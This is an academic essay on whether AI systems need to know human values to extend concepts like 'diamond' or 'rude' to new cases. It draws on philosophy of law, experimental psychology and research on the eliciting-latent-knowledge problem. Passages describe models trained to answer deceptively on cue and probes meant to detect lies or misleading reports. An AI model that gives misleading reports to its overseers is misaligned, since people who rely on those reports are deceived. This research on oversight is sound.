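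Defenders of separation need not claim that the description is simple. Blackburn replied to McDowell in 1981 that people are complicated, and it would be no surprise if the things that provoke one of their reactions had nothing else in common. On his view, the villagers are still reacting to ordinary features of the world. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed in 2009 that a thick concept can contain a description that is only partly filled in. On their account, to call a way of sharing things out "just" is to say that it is good because of certain features of the division, without listing those features.

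Both replies may succeed against McDowell's view of what value judgements are, but on either one the visitor still needs information about the villagers' values. On Blackburn's account he needs a good model of their reactions, and on Elstein and Hurka's he needs to know which features they think make something good or bad. He could do without this information only if the strict version of separation were true, so that a neutral description available in advance fixed every case.

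McDowell's argument doesn't carry over directly to diamonds, because a neutral description can pick out diamonds in every familiar case, but no such description picks out what is rude. Each time a villager marks something as rude, the label also carries a little information about what the villagers mind, so a learner with enough labels might pick up their point of view. A clip labelled "the diamond is on the pedestal" carries almost no information about what the labellers care about. If a factual concept does come to depend on purposes once its familiar features stop occurring together, then a learner trained on factual labels is worse placed than the visitor learning "rude".

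### Was there an answer before anyone decided?

A critic could accept all these examples but deny that they reveal any missing information. If nothing settled how to treat the visiting pilot until the organisers decided, there was no right answer for a system to give beforehand. This objection is especially awkward for Flint and colleagues, because their formal definition of a safe reporter covers only questions that have objective answers, while their conclusion about values draws on cases where the concept itself needs revising.

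The argument still holds because people act on the answers they get. Suppose the reporter says "yes, the diamond is in the vault", the owner approves the plan, and she then finds a heap of dust on the pedestal. Learning that her question had no determinate answer would not comfort her. If anyone had described this outcome to her beforehand, she would have said "that's not what I'd call having my diamond", and a trustworthy reporter needed to take that fact about her into account.

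Hart noted that some lawyers prefer to say that a rule's purposes are already latent in it, so a judge facing a doubtful case discovers the answer rather than making it. He thought that accepting this would mean revising our conception of a rule, and he declined to do so. He found it less mysterious to say that laws are incomplete and that judges must fill the gaps by reference to social aims. He also worried that the lawyers' description would make every legal question seem as open as the doubtful ones. But anyone who wants to predict the judge's ruling has to know the aims under either description.

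So if the objection holds, the system has to predict what people would decide rather than judge whether the word applies, which is harder. Schauer notes that Hart left judges fairly open-ended discretion in the penumbra, while Fuller's appeal to purpose was meant to constrain them more. If Hart is right, two judges with the same aims might reasonably rule differently on roller skates, and even complete knowledge of their aims would not be enough to predict either ruling.

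### Why not just describe the case?

Perhaps the system doesn't need to extend the concept. It could tell the owner, "The plan will grind the diamond to powder and leave the powder in the vault", and let her decide. That would preserve most of what Christiano and colleagues hoped for.

Flint and colleagues agree that people can always break a high-level concept into more basic ones, and that arguing about whether something is *really* a diamond is a waste of time. But they say nobody knows how to complete this process of breaking concepts down. They cite Rudolf Carnap, who tried and failed in *The Logical Structure of the World* to express philosophy and science in a language of perfectly precise sensory experience.

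This reply is weaker than it looks, because the owner only needs a language in which this case is clear, not every possible case, and the word "powder" is enough for that. Flint and colleagues also say that a fully basic language isn't necessary, because people can revise their high-level concepts as they go.

A better reply is that any description short enough to read leaves nearly everything out. A report of the plan should mention the grinding and omit the new pattern of scratches on the pedestal, and whoever writes it has to know which of these the owner would want to hear about. That is easy here, but much harder with a drug that slightly alters dozens of hormones, or with surgery that turns a dog into its mirror image, where the owner may not know that the change could matter. A cautious system can mention more than it needs to, and the owner can ask questions. Describing the case therefore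 reduces what the system has to know about her values, but it would remove the need entirely only if she could read everything.

### Whose goals?

The pilot example doesn't support Flint and colleagues' conclusion that extending a concept takes an "intimate understanding of our values". Someone who knew that the organisers cared about safety and insurance could have predicted what they would do, without any view about justice or the good life.

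Hart similarly points out that the word "ought" need not express a moral judgement. A poisoner whose victim survives may say, "I ought to have given her a second dose." Under the Nazis, a court might choose a criminal's sentence purely to terrify the public. Hart says such a decision would be intelligent and purposive rather than mechanical, and would serve the regime's aims. The goals that guide a doubtful case can therefore be narrow or even evil.

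Knowledge of such goals is still value information, but the argument now supports a more modest conclusion, since a designer might reasonably hope to write the relevant goals down. However, these local goals are also made of concepts, and the features that usually occur together in those concepts can separate in new cases. Suppose the owner cares only about resale value. That settles the case of the dust, but not Christiano and colleagues' case of a thief who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time. The stone's resale value then depends on whether buyers want an old diamond for its looks, its history, or the knowledge that nobody has tampered with it. Applying even the owner's narrow goal to a strange enough case therefore takes information about what many other people care about.

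### How strong a "requires" is left?

The constitutive reading, on which values help make an answer right, holds for some concepts. It holds for "mother", at least when three women each have a claim. It probably doesn't hold for "diamond" as the name of a material, if Putnam and Kripke are right about such words. "The diamond", meaning the owner's stone, is harder to classify, because values help make that answer right only under Miles's unproved assumption that the right answer is the one she would settle on.

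The necessity reading does not depend on people's decision creating the answer, because a reporter they rely on has to anticipate that decision either way. But the argument for this reading has a gap. Even if people decide based on their goals, it does not follow that a forecaster has to know those goals. A shopkeeper can learn from old receipts that customers buy umbrellas when it rains, without considering whether they dislike getting wet. Similarly, a system might study how people revised "death", "mother" and "species", and continue the pattern.

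A shopkeeper's receipts predict umbrella sales well only while customers behave as before. If somebody invents a light coat that keeps the whole body dry, a shopkeeper who knows why people bought umbrellas can see that sales will fall, but one who has only the receipts can't. Cases far from the training data pose the same problem. A record of past revisions also contains some value information, since each revision shows which part of a concept people cared enough to keep. A system with no value information therefore seems unlikely to extend a concept reliably where equally sound revisions conflict, although nobody has proved that this is impossible.

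Where sound revisions of a concept agree, the argument gives no reason to think value information is necessary. If a thief swaps the diamond for glass and hides the theft from every camera, the case is far outside those a person could label, but no sensible revision of "diamond" would include the glass. The argument therefore supports the necessity claim only for cases where sound revisions disagree, and its scope depends on how common those cases are.

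## Do people draw on their values when they apply concepts?

The argument from concept revision assumes that people's goals affect how they apply words to unfamiliar cases. Psychologists and philosophers have tested a similar claim. They write two stories that share the facts that seem relevant, but give one an outcome that most people would consider worse. Then they check whether people still apply the same word to both.

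### The chairman and the environment

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one story, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. In the other story, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

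Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about the benefit, 23% said that he helped it intentionally. Knobe then gave 42 people a military version, in which a lieutenant sends a squad up a hill without caring what happens to the soldiers. When the order moved the soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 30% said he had done so intentionally.

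Knobe also asked how much blame or praise the chairman and the lieutenant deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. Blame averaged 4.8 and praise averaged 1.4. People who gave more of either were more likely to call the side effect intentional (a correlation of 0.53). He suggested that people's greater willingness to blame than to praise may explain why they apply "intentional" unevenly.

Later experiments found similar patterns with words that seem more factual. In *Causal Judgment and Moral Judgment* (2008), Knobe and Ben Fraser described a receptionist who runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. The department allows assistants to take pens but not professors, and people agreed more readily that the professor had caused the problem than that the assistant had. In *The Epistemic Side-Effect Effect* (2010), Beebe and Buckwalter reported that people are also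 readier to say the chairman *knew* the programme would harm the environment than that he knew it would help, although he hears the same kind of forecast in both stories. The original chairman finding has replicated well, including in Many Labs 2 (2018), a project that reran well-known psychology experiments and tested this one with thousands of participants.

However, people's values may affect their answers without being part of the concept. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate, divides the proposed explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that don't. Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman favoured the second kind. They accept, as Knobe notes in his reply, that moral considerations affect how people use the word "intentionally". But they think people want to blame the chairman, and so avoid saying "he didn't do it intentionally" because it sounds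 like an excuse.

Knobe's experiments can't show which of these explanations is right, because both predict more "yes" answers when people blame the chairman more. He also acknowledged that side effects might be unintentional even if people ordinarily call them intentional. The two chairmen may also have done different things, since the one who harmed the environment knowingly ignored a reason against the programme and the other had no such reason to ignore. "Intentionally" might then describe a fact about the decision, but a system could recognise that fact only if it knew that people count environmental harm as a reason against a programme.

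On all of these accounts, people's answers depend on what they object to, so a system would have to learn something about their values to predict those answers. The accounts differ on whether the system should imitate them. If Adams and Steadman are right, a system that imitates the answers will have learned when people want to blame somebody rather than when somebody acted intentionally.

### Guide dogs and monkeys

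Experiments with legal rules come closer to testing concept extrapolation, because people often have to apply rules to cases the rule-makers didn't consider. In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Rodríguez Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) took up Hart and Fuller's problem by asking what the people who have to follow rules think rules are. Experiments in this tradition vary a rule's text and its purpose separately.

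Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, ran such an experiment with four rules: no vehicles in the park, no dogs in the restaurant, no shoes inside and no shooting wild animals. The restaurant's rule is meant to prevent unruly pets from disturbing customers. In one case, a man brings an unruly dog, which violates both the rule's text and its purpose. In another, a blind man brings a well-trained guide dog, which violates only the text. In a third, a customer brings an unruly pet monkey, which violates only the purpose. In the last, some colleagues come without any animals, which violates neither.

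Each of 115 people rated 16 such cases on a seven-point scale for whether the person had broken the rule. Both the rule's text and its purpose affected their ratings. Going against the text raised the average rating by 3.08 points in stories from an earlier study and by 2.78 points in new stories that Nunes and colleagues wrote to match them.

The earlier study, by Flanagan and colleagues (2023), also varied how long people had to answer. When people had to respond within 4 seconds, the share who said the rule was broken rose by about 48 percentage points if the act went against the rule's text, and by 39 if it went against its purpose. When they had to wait 15 seconds, the increases were 66 and 24 points. One proposed explanation is that the delay lets people suppress an immediate moral response. That would suggest the influence of purpose is partly a bias that people correct when they reflect.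 But the people who had to wait also had to write a short justification, and it is easier to justify an answer by quoting a rule than by explaining what it is for. Purpose also still had a considerable effect after the delay.

This evidence is limited because people can let a rule's purpose guide their verdict without changing how they apply its words. Somebody who says that the monkey's owner broke the rule against dogs, for example, presumably doesn't think that a monkey is a dog. To find out whether the purpose also affects how people apply the words, an experimenter has to ask about the rule and about the facts separately, using the same items.

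### Is this dog large?

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, did this with 3,373 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They invented codes for clothing in an office or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features. A dog broke the pet code if it was large, was not well groomed or appeared aggressive. A meal broke its code if it had a high sugar content, a significant amount of fried food, or less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. They gathered 2,000 pictures or comments for each code.

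In the descriptive condition, people looked at a dog and answered three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was large, without being told about a pet code. The researchers then applied the code themselves, counting the dog as a violation if the person had answered "yes" to any question. In the normative condition, other people read the code, said whether the dog broke it, and marked which of the three features justified their answer. Twenty people judged each item in each condition.

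The descriptive condition yielded more violations for all four codes. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. One would expect both procedures to yield violations equally often, because each code mentions only its three features. People in the descriptive condition also answered "yes" more often to the questions about 11 of the 12 features.

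The difference was largest for items that people found hard to classify. The verdicts in the two conditions differed significantly for 37.8% of all meals, and for 63.3% of the meals on which at least a fifth of the descriptive labels disagreed with the rest. For the comments, the overall figure was only 3.5%, which is no more than chance would produce at the 5% significance level that Balagopalan and colleagues used. The evidence from comments is therefore mainly the small shift in the average.

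Part of the gap may come from how the researchers combined the descriptive answers. If people wrongly answered "yes" to each question 10% of the time, independently, the combined answers would mark about 27% of harmless items as violations. This method of combining answers can't explain why the answers about single features also differed. People who have just said that a dog is allowed have a reason not to mark it as large, to stay consistent. But the verdicts did not change significantly when Balagopalan and colleagues asked some people about the features first, or when they asked whether the item complied with the code instead of whether it broke it.

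People in the normative condition might also have understood the words differently because they knew what the code was for. For example, they might have called a dog large because it was large for an apartment, even if it was not large for a dog. To test this, Balagopalan and colleagues added a condition in which people knew the context but answered only the factual questions. For dogs, the instructions mentioned animals that "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". The answers still differed significantly from the normative ones, and for meals and dogs they did not differ significantly from the descriptive answers given without the context.

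This fits poorly with Flint and colleagues' argument, because they expect people's purposes to affect how they apply a concept. The researchers told people roughly what the question was for, but this made little difference in the two settings with the biggest gaps. But the study is only a weak test of their claim, because a medium-sized dog is a borderline case of a familiar concept, and Flint and colleagues have in mind cases so new that people have to revise the concept.

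Balagopalan and colleagues propose that people weigh mistakes differently in the two conditions. Wrongly saying that a dog breaks the code may harm its owner, whereas wrongly describing it as large is only a mistake about the dog. Suppose a labeller is 60% confident that a dog is large. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should say "yes" whenever she is more than 50% confident, so she says "yes" here. If wrongly excluding a dog is three times as bad as wrongly admitting one, she should say "yes" only above 75%, the point at which the expected harms are equal (0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3). She would then call the same dog large in one survey but not in the other, without changing her mind about its size or about what "large" means.

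If this is right, values affect when people are willing to apply a word, and the concept can stay the same. That fits the objection Adams and Steadman raised about "intentionally". The normative answers may still be right. Balagopalan and colleagues say their participants are not obviously making errors, and a building manager who gives owners the benefit of the doubt may be doing her job well. But the study didn't measure how bad people thought each mistake was, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

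It also matters for the easy cases that Christiano and colleagues want to train on. A labeller who is 99% sure that a Great Dane is large will say "yes" whether her threshold is 50% or 75%. People reveal their thresholds only in close calls, which the easy set leaves out. Even with perfect labels on easy cases, a reporter would therefore not learn how much confidence the vault's owner wants before it answers "yes". The designers can set a high threshold themselves, but then they are supplying information about which mistakes she minds more.

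Balagopalan and colleagues next trained standard image and text classifiers on either the descriptive or the normative labels, and tested how well each predicted people's normative judgements about new items. The models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more often flagged items that people would have allowed. On average, switching from normative to descriptive labels reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For comments, using a larger model raised accuracy by 2.12%, while training the smaller model on normative labels instead of descriptive ones raised it by 5.54%. These models' accuracy varied a lot between training runs, so the comparison is rough.

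Adding descriptive labels would not have fixed the problem, because they record answers to a different question from the one in the test. This supports Miles's premise that factual labels leave out information about values. It does not show that a system needs that information to extend a factual concept, because the test items came from the same collections as the training items and only the question changed. If an owner only wants to know whether her dog is large, the descriptive model was trained on the more suitable labels.

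The sizes of these effects may differ in other data. Balagopalan and colleagues chose items in which at least one prohibited feature could arguably be present, so their sample had more difficult cases than a random one would. The participants were all online workers in the United States or Canada, and their judgments had no real consequences. Moderators whose decisions do have consequences might be even more reluctant to find a violation, or they might worry more about missing one.

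### Language models as judges

Companies now use language models to do much of this labelling, and some courts have begun to consult them. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how the US judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". It therefore matters in practice whether purpose and harm affect these models' judgments as they affect people's.

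Language models come close to people's judgments on rules like the one about dogs in restaurants. Nunes and colleagues tested 13 models across their experiments. In the first, they gave four models the old stories and new ones written after the models' training data ended. All four models considered both the text of a rule and its purpose, as people did. They also gave the text less weight in the new stories, as people did, although the researchers had expected no difference. In a later experiment with four newer and cheaper models, the median correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was about 0.91, and the correlation never fell below 0.775, even when the instructions and answer scale changed.

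However, a model's answers to the same case vary less than different people's answers do. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of answers to the same case was 1.16 points among people, but only 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.57 for GPT-4o, even though Nunes and colleagues had adjusted the randomness of each model's output to match human variation as closely as they could. If half the public would excuse the blind man with his guide dog and half wouldn't, a judge who asks one model repeatedly may never learn that the public is divided.

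More opportunity to think also affects models differently from people. People who had to wait relied more on a rule's text. In an experiment added in 2026, Nunes and colleagues varied how much five recent models reasoned before answering. Three showed no detectable change. Claude Sonnet 5 relied less on the text as it reasoned more, and GPT-OSS 120B found fewer violations when it reasoned more than the minimum. The comparison with people is loose because the models, unlike the people who waited, did not have to justify their answers.

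Some models are stricter than people about whether behaviour fits a norm. In *The Culture Within* (2026), three people and two model judges assessed whether 65 responses were in line with a documented cultural norm. The models agreed with the people about 86% of the time. When they disagreed, the model was usually the stricter one, although the numbers are small (13 of 15 disagreements for one model and 12 of 14 for the other). *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) similarly reports that when somebody violates a social norm, models favour punishment and intervention more than the human participants, who generally preferred restraint.

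This resembles the harshness of the classifiers trained on descriptive labels, but neither study shows that the cause is the same. A model might be strict because it was trained on factual labels, because its developers rewarded caution, or because it has no reason to worry about the person it is judging.

Models' judgments also depend on how the question is asked. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models 500 conversations between users and AI assistants, along with 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published guidelines for its own models. Each model judged whether the conversations broke each rule, once seeing that rule by itself and once seeing the full list. Depending on the model, 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules got significantly different verdicts in the two settings. For almost all of these rules, the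 model found fewer violations when it saw the full list. In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally considered safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation of the rule when it saw all 57.

Liao and colleagues did not give people the same task, so their results don't show whether the models differ from human judges here. The results also don't show which verdict is right. Lawyers also read a rule in light of the rules around it, and doing so can be reasonable. But a model's verdicts depend on which other rules it was given, and that matters to anyone who trains a system on them.

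Language models also reproduce the chairman asymmetry, but only after fine-tuning, the stage of training in which developers teach them to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) compared fine-tuned models with pretrained ones, which have only learned to predict text. The models rated, from 0 to 10, how intentional the side effect was in each of 80 short stories about people who cause a side effect without caring about it. The side effect was harmful in half the stories and beneficial in the other half. For comparison, the paper cites an earlier study in which 22 people rated 20 of the stories.

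| | Harmful side effect | Helpful side effect | Difference | Difference before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 | 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 | 0.39 |

The fine-tuned models all show the asymmetry, but its size ranges from about half the human figure to almost twice that figure. The small differences before fine-tuning are hard to interpret. The text these models learned from presumably reflects the asymmetry, and Raimondi and colleagues think fine-tuning amplified something already present in the models. A pretrained model may also be bad at following an instruction to rate a story, in which case its ratings are weak evidence of how it would apply "intentionally".

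Raimondi and colleagues treat the asymmetry as a bias and try to remove it. They ran the same story through the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model, and at one layer replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the pretrained model's. With the best choice of layer, the difference fell to 0.00 for Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 for Gemma-2-9B. The models' average scores on four standard tests fell by no more than about 1.5 percentage points, though Mistral's score on a test of truthfulness fell by almost 10. The activations at a layer carry forward the results of all the earlier layers, so the swap discards much of what the model gained from fine-tuning along with the asymmetry. Even a method that removed the asymmetry alone would improve the model only if "intentionally" ought to mean the same thing for harmful and helpful side effects, and Knobe and his critics disagree about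 that.

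## Do some concepts extend the same way whatever one values?

Conclusions about "rude" and "intentional" may not apply to "diamond". People's values affect how they judge a chairman or a dog owner, but any competent observer might form the concept of a hard object sitting on a pedestal and extend it the same way, whatever they wanted. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed the fullest case for this view. If he is right, the necessity reading is false for many factual concepts, because a system could learn how to extend them by studying the world, without learning what anybody cares about.

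### What a mouse needs to know about a cat

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the fact that most details of a thing have no predictable effect on anything far away. In *Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of his work, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) give the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The movement of each hair on the cat has no effect the mouse could predict, because noise quickly swamps it. The cat's position and direction matter to the mouse, and would also matter to a dog chasing the cat or a photographer following it. Observers with different goals therefore have reason to track the same few quantities.

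Wentworth claims that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, which keep the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts. He also claims that a wide range of minds and machines will arrive at approximately the same concepts. Such information can often be found in many places. For example, one can estimate how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of its metal, but one cannot tell from a distant patch how a single atom is jiggling.

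An early result, the telephone theorem, describes information passed along a chain, as in the children's game. Each link can lose information about the first message but can't add any, so the amount falls until it levels off, and what remains passes along essentially intact. Chan and colleagues proved this formally, but they point out that the theorem describes an infinitely long chain. It doesn't cover the shorter distances where most useful concepts apply, such as the few feet within which a gear's speed matters to someone.

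### Two cameras

A newer result avoids infinite distances. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two observers with different concepts can be sure of translating between them. Their observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. To explain how the parts are related, each of them uses a latent variable, a quantity that they infer rather than observe. Alice's latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

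1. Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once someone knows the latent Λ, seeing X₁ tells them nothing more about X₂.
2. Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Suppose two accurate cameras record the vault. Each recording shows whether the diamond is on the pedestal (d), plus a random flicker specific to that camera (a or b), so X₁ = (d, a) and X₂ = (d, b). Here d is a natural latent, because it can be read from either recording and the recordings are otherwise unrelated. The flicker a is not a natural latent, because it can't be read from X₂. Bob might have an odd concept that combines d and a. That concept still explains everything the recordings have in common, and Alice can recover d from it by ignoring a.

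Wentworth and Lorell prove that this always works. X₁ alone determines Alice's latent, and so does X₂ alone, so her latent is information that the two parts share. Bob's latent has to account for everything they share, so it must contain Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, and to be sure of translating from either one, Alice needs a latent that each part alone determines. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a later post, gives a different, shorter proof of the first result.

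The conditions need to hold only approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually match unless the coin is nearly fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result.

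Not everything has a good natural latent, though. If the second camera was wrong 10% of the time, a single frame would leave about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about a diamond that was equally likely to be there or not. A hundred frames with independent errors would leave almost none. The best candidates are therefore things that leave many traces, such as the temperature of a gas, which one can measure in any sizeable portion of it.

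The theorem gives conditions under which translation is possible, but it doesn't show that a learner will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell expect many learners to do so, since a natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how the two parts are related, but they present this as an intuition. In 2023, Chan and colleagues noted that no theorem showed that different learners converge, or that natural abstractions are distinct and countable rather than blending into one another, and the 2025 result doesn't show either.

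### How a child learns "tree"

Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. They infer that babies must do nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word.

Five yes-or-no labels have only 32 possible combinations, so they can single out one category from at most 32 candidates. A world with just ten yes-or-no features has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible categories. (A parent who picks good examples to point at conveys somewhat more than the labels alone.) A child who learns "tree" from five examples must therefore have started with a very short list of candidates. On Wentworth's view, the list is short because the world contains few patterns worth naming, and trees are one of them. Isolated groups of people who live among trees should therefore all end up with a word for them.

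The arithmetic proves that children start with a strong bias, but not that the bias comes from the world. It could also come from the brains, bodies and needs that children share. A creature that ate bark or lived for ten thousand years might start with a different bias. Chan and colleagues therefore treat similarities between human minds as only weak evidence about minds in general.

People also disagree about borderline cases. The same person may classify an acorn, a potted seedling or a felled trunk as a tree one day and not the next. A defender of natural abstractions can reply that a cluster may be precisely defined even when it's unclear whether some things belong to it. A biologist can precisely measure the average and spread of beak lengths in two species of finch and still be unable to place a bird whose beak length falls midway between them. On this view, "tree" refers to the cluster,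 and uncertainty about the seedling doesn't make the cluster less precise.

That reply preserves the concept but doesn't give a verdict on the new case. Suppose a contractor has promised to deliver a hundred trees and arrives with a hundred seedlings. A customer replanting a hillside may be satisfied, but one who wanted shade for a wedding next month won't be. Both customers know exactly what the pattern is. Miles's claim is about cases like this, where the pattern leaves the answer open and somebody still needs an answer.

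### Do different networks converge?

If the short list comes from the world, artificial learners should find it too. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different designs, tasks and data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

Their main measure is the share of neighbours that two networks have in common. A picture's neighbours are the other pictures that a network represents most similarly to it. If two networks share three neighbours out of ten, they score 0.3 on that picture. Across 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks in a standard collection shared more neighbours with one another, while the weaker models varied. Huh and colleagues then gave Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the captions to language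 models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models, even though the language models had processed only words and most of the vision models only images.

They suggest that fewer ways of representing the world work for many tasks than for one, so systems trained on more tasks have less room to differ. If so, the result applies to general learners but not to every learner. CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures paired with text, matched the language models especially well, but it matched them less well after further training on the single task of sorting images into categories. The task a system is trained on evidently still has some influence on which things it treats as alike.

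Part of the original trend was a statistical artefact. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks that use more numbers to represent each item can score higher on some measures by chance. Deeper networks can also score higher by chance, because they have more layers and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, measured the resulting scores, and counted only agreement above that level.

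They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The correction lowered the correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models better on which items were close together, but not on how close they were.

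In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that the agreement extends beyond immediate neighbours. They joined all the items into one network by repeatedly adding the shortest link between two separate groups, then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also generally grew with the models' ability. When they required the shared links to have similar lengths as well, agreement weakened, and under strict requirements the more capable models agreed little more than the less capable ones. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some convergence among models that predict how an environment will change, within limits that depend on their architecture.

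The lack of agreement about distance matters for concept extrapolation. Two networks might both place a strange new gem nearest to the diamonds, but one might place it among them and the other far from them. A system that calls something a diamond only if it is close enough to known diamonds would then give different answers depending on which network it used.

It is also unclear what the networks are converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that their representations line up but rejects the Platonic reading, arguing that a statistical model of reality isn't the kind of thing representations could converge to. A more ordinary explanation is that the networks learned from photographs people chose to take and sentences people chose to write, so some of the agreement may come from human interests rather than from the world alone. People had a part in selecting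 the data in all of these experiments, so the experiments can't separate the two explanations.

Similar representations also don't guarantee similar behaviour. Chan and colleagues mention that separate training runs of BERT, an early language model, generalised differently. D'Amour and colleagues' fifty image networks also generalised differently from one another.

### From easy questions to hard ones

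Even if a network contains the right concept, someone has to find it using easy labels. Researchers test this with probes, small classifiers that use a network's internal activity to predict, for example, whether a statement is true. A probe is a very simple version of the reporter from the vault example.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment designed around the vault problem. Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared with a question and to make systematic mistakes when the name Bob appeared. They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice's name and tested them on harder questions with Bob's. The probes still tended to pick out the right answer when the model gave the wrong one, although they did less well than on easy questions.

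The probes received no information about values, yet they still tracked a factual concept in cases where the model's output was misleading. This counts against a general pessimism about easy labels. But the hard questions in this experiment were something like longer sums, whose answers are as clear as those of short ones. The experiment tests whether a probe can find a concept that stays intact, and it provides little evidence about concepts that have splintered.

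Other probes have failed on much smaller changes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that probes trained on plain factual statements did badly on statements containing "not". The probes had presumably learned to detect something that accompanies truth in plain statements, just as S accompanies R on the easy vault cases. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that training on both plain and negated statements produces probes that handle both. This fix required more varied factual statements, but no information about what people want. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple examples of honesty and dishonesty and tested them on deception in more realistic situations. The probes worked well, but the researchers judged them not yet good enough to serve as a robust defence.

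### Finding the concept that people meant

Like a bias towards simplicity, the natural abstraction hypothesis counts against the two compound rules in the vault example but doesn't help decide between S (what the screen shows) and R (where the diamond is). What the screen shows is also a real pattern, and a guard, an insurer and a thief all have reasons to track it. Convergence makes both concepts available but doesn't show which one the owner's labels were about.

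Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents. But this requires information about what the owner meant, which need not concern her values. If the list of candidates is short enough, a few well-chosen labels could settle the meaning of a great many factual words.

Translation might also be possible in principle but impractical. Chan and colleagues give the extreme example of a code that is easy to apply and practically impossible to reverse, even though the coded message contains all the information in the original. A reporter would have to compute Alice's concept from Bob's, and a theorem that Alice's concept is some function of Bob's doesn't guarantee that anyone can compute that function.

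A learner's goals can also matter earlier, when it chooses what to summarise. Dolphins belong with fish if one wants to predict body shape and habitat, but with mammals if one wants to predict how they breathe and feed their young. Defenders of the hypothesis can accept this, because the data determine which grouping works best once someone has chosen what to predict, and a general-purpose learner can keep both groupings. Chan and colleagues allow in their account of the hypothesis that slightly different abstractions may suit learners with different values and environments, while Wentworth claims that this leaves very little ambiguity.

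Which information counts as redundant depends on how one divides the world into parts. Chan and colleagues describe two particles that are always on the same side of a line. The position of either particle reveals which side both are on, so the side is redundant information. But a physicist could also describe the pair by its midpoint and the gap between the particles. The gap alone doesn't reveal the side, so under this description the side is no longer redundant. Both descriptions are common in physics, and the theory doesn't yet determine which one to use. *Natural Latents* assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on the two parts. A commenter on *Natural latents the concepts* raises a related worry that the approach starts from the idea that dogs are things and works backwards, whereas thermodynamics started from observations about heat and reached its concepts later.

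A harder problem for safety is that the guarantees are averages, so even very close agreement on ordinary cases puts almost no limit on disagreement in rare ones. Suppose the cameras show the wrong location for the diamond in one case out of a million. Knowing what the cameras show then leaves only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about where the diamond is, several thousand times less than the coin example allowed. The two latents are practically the same by the theorem's standard, but they differ in exactly the case where a thief has tampered with the cameras.

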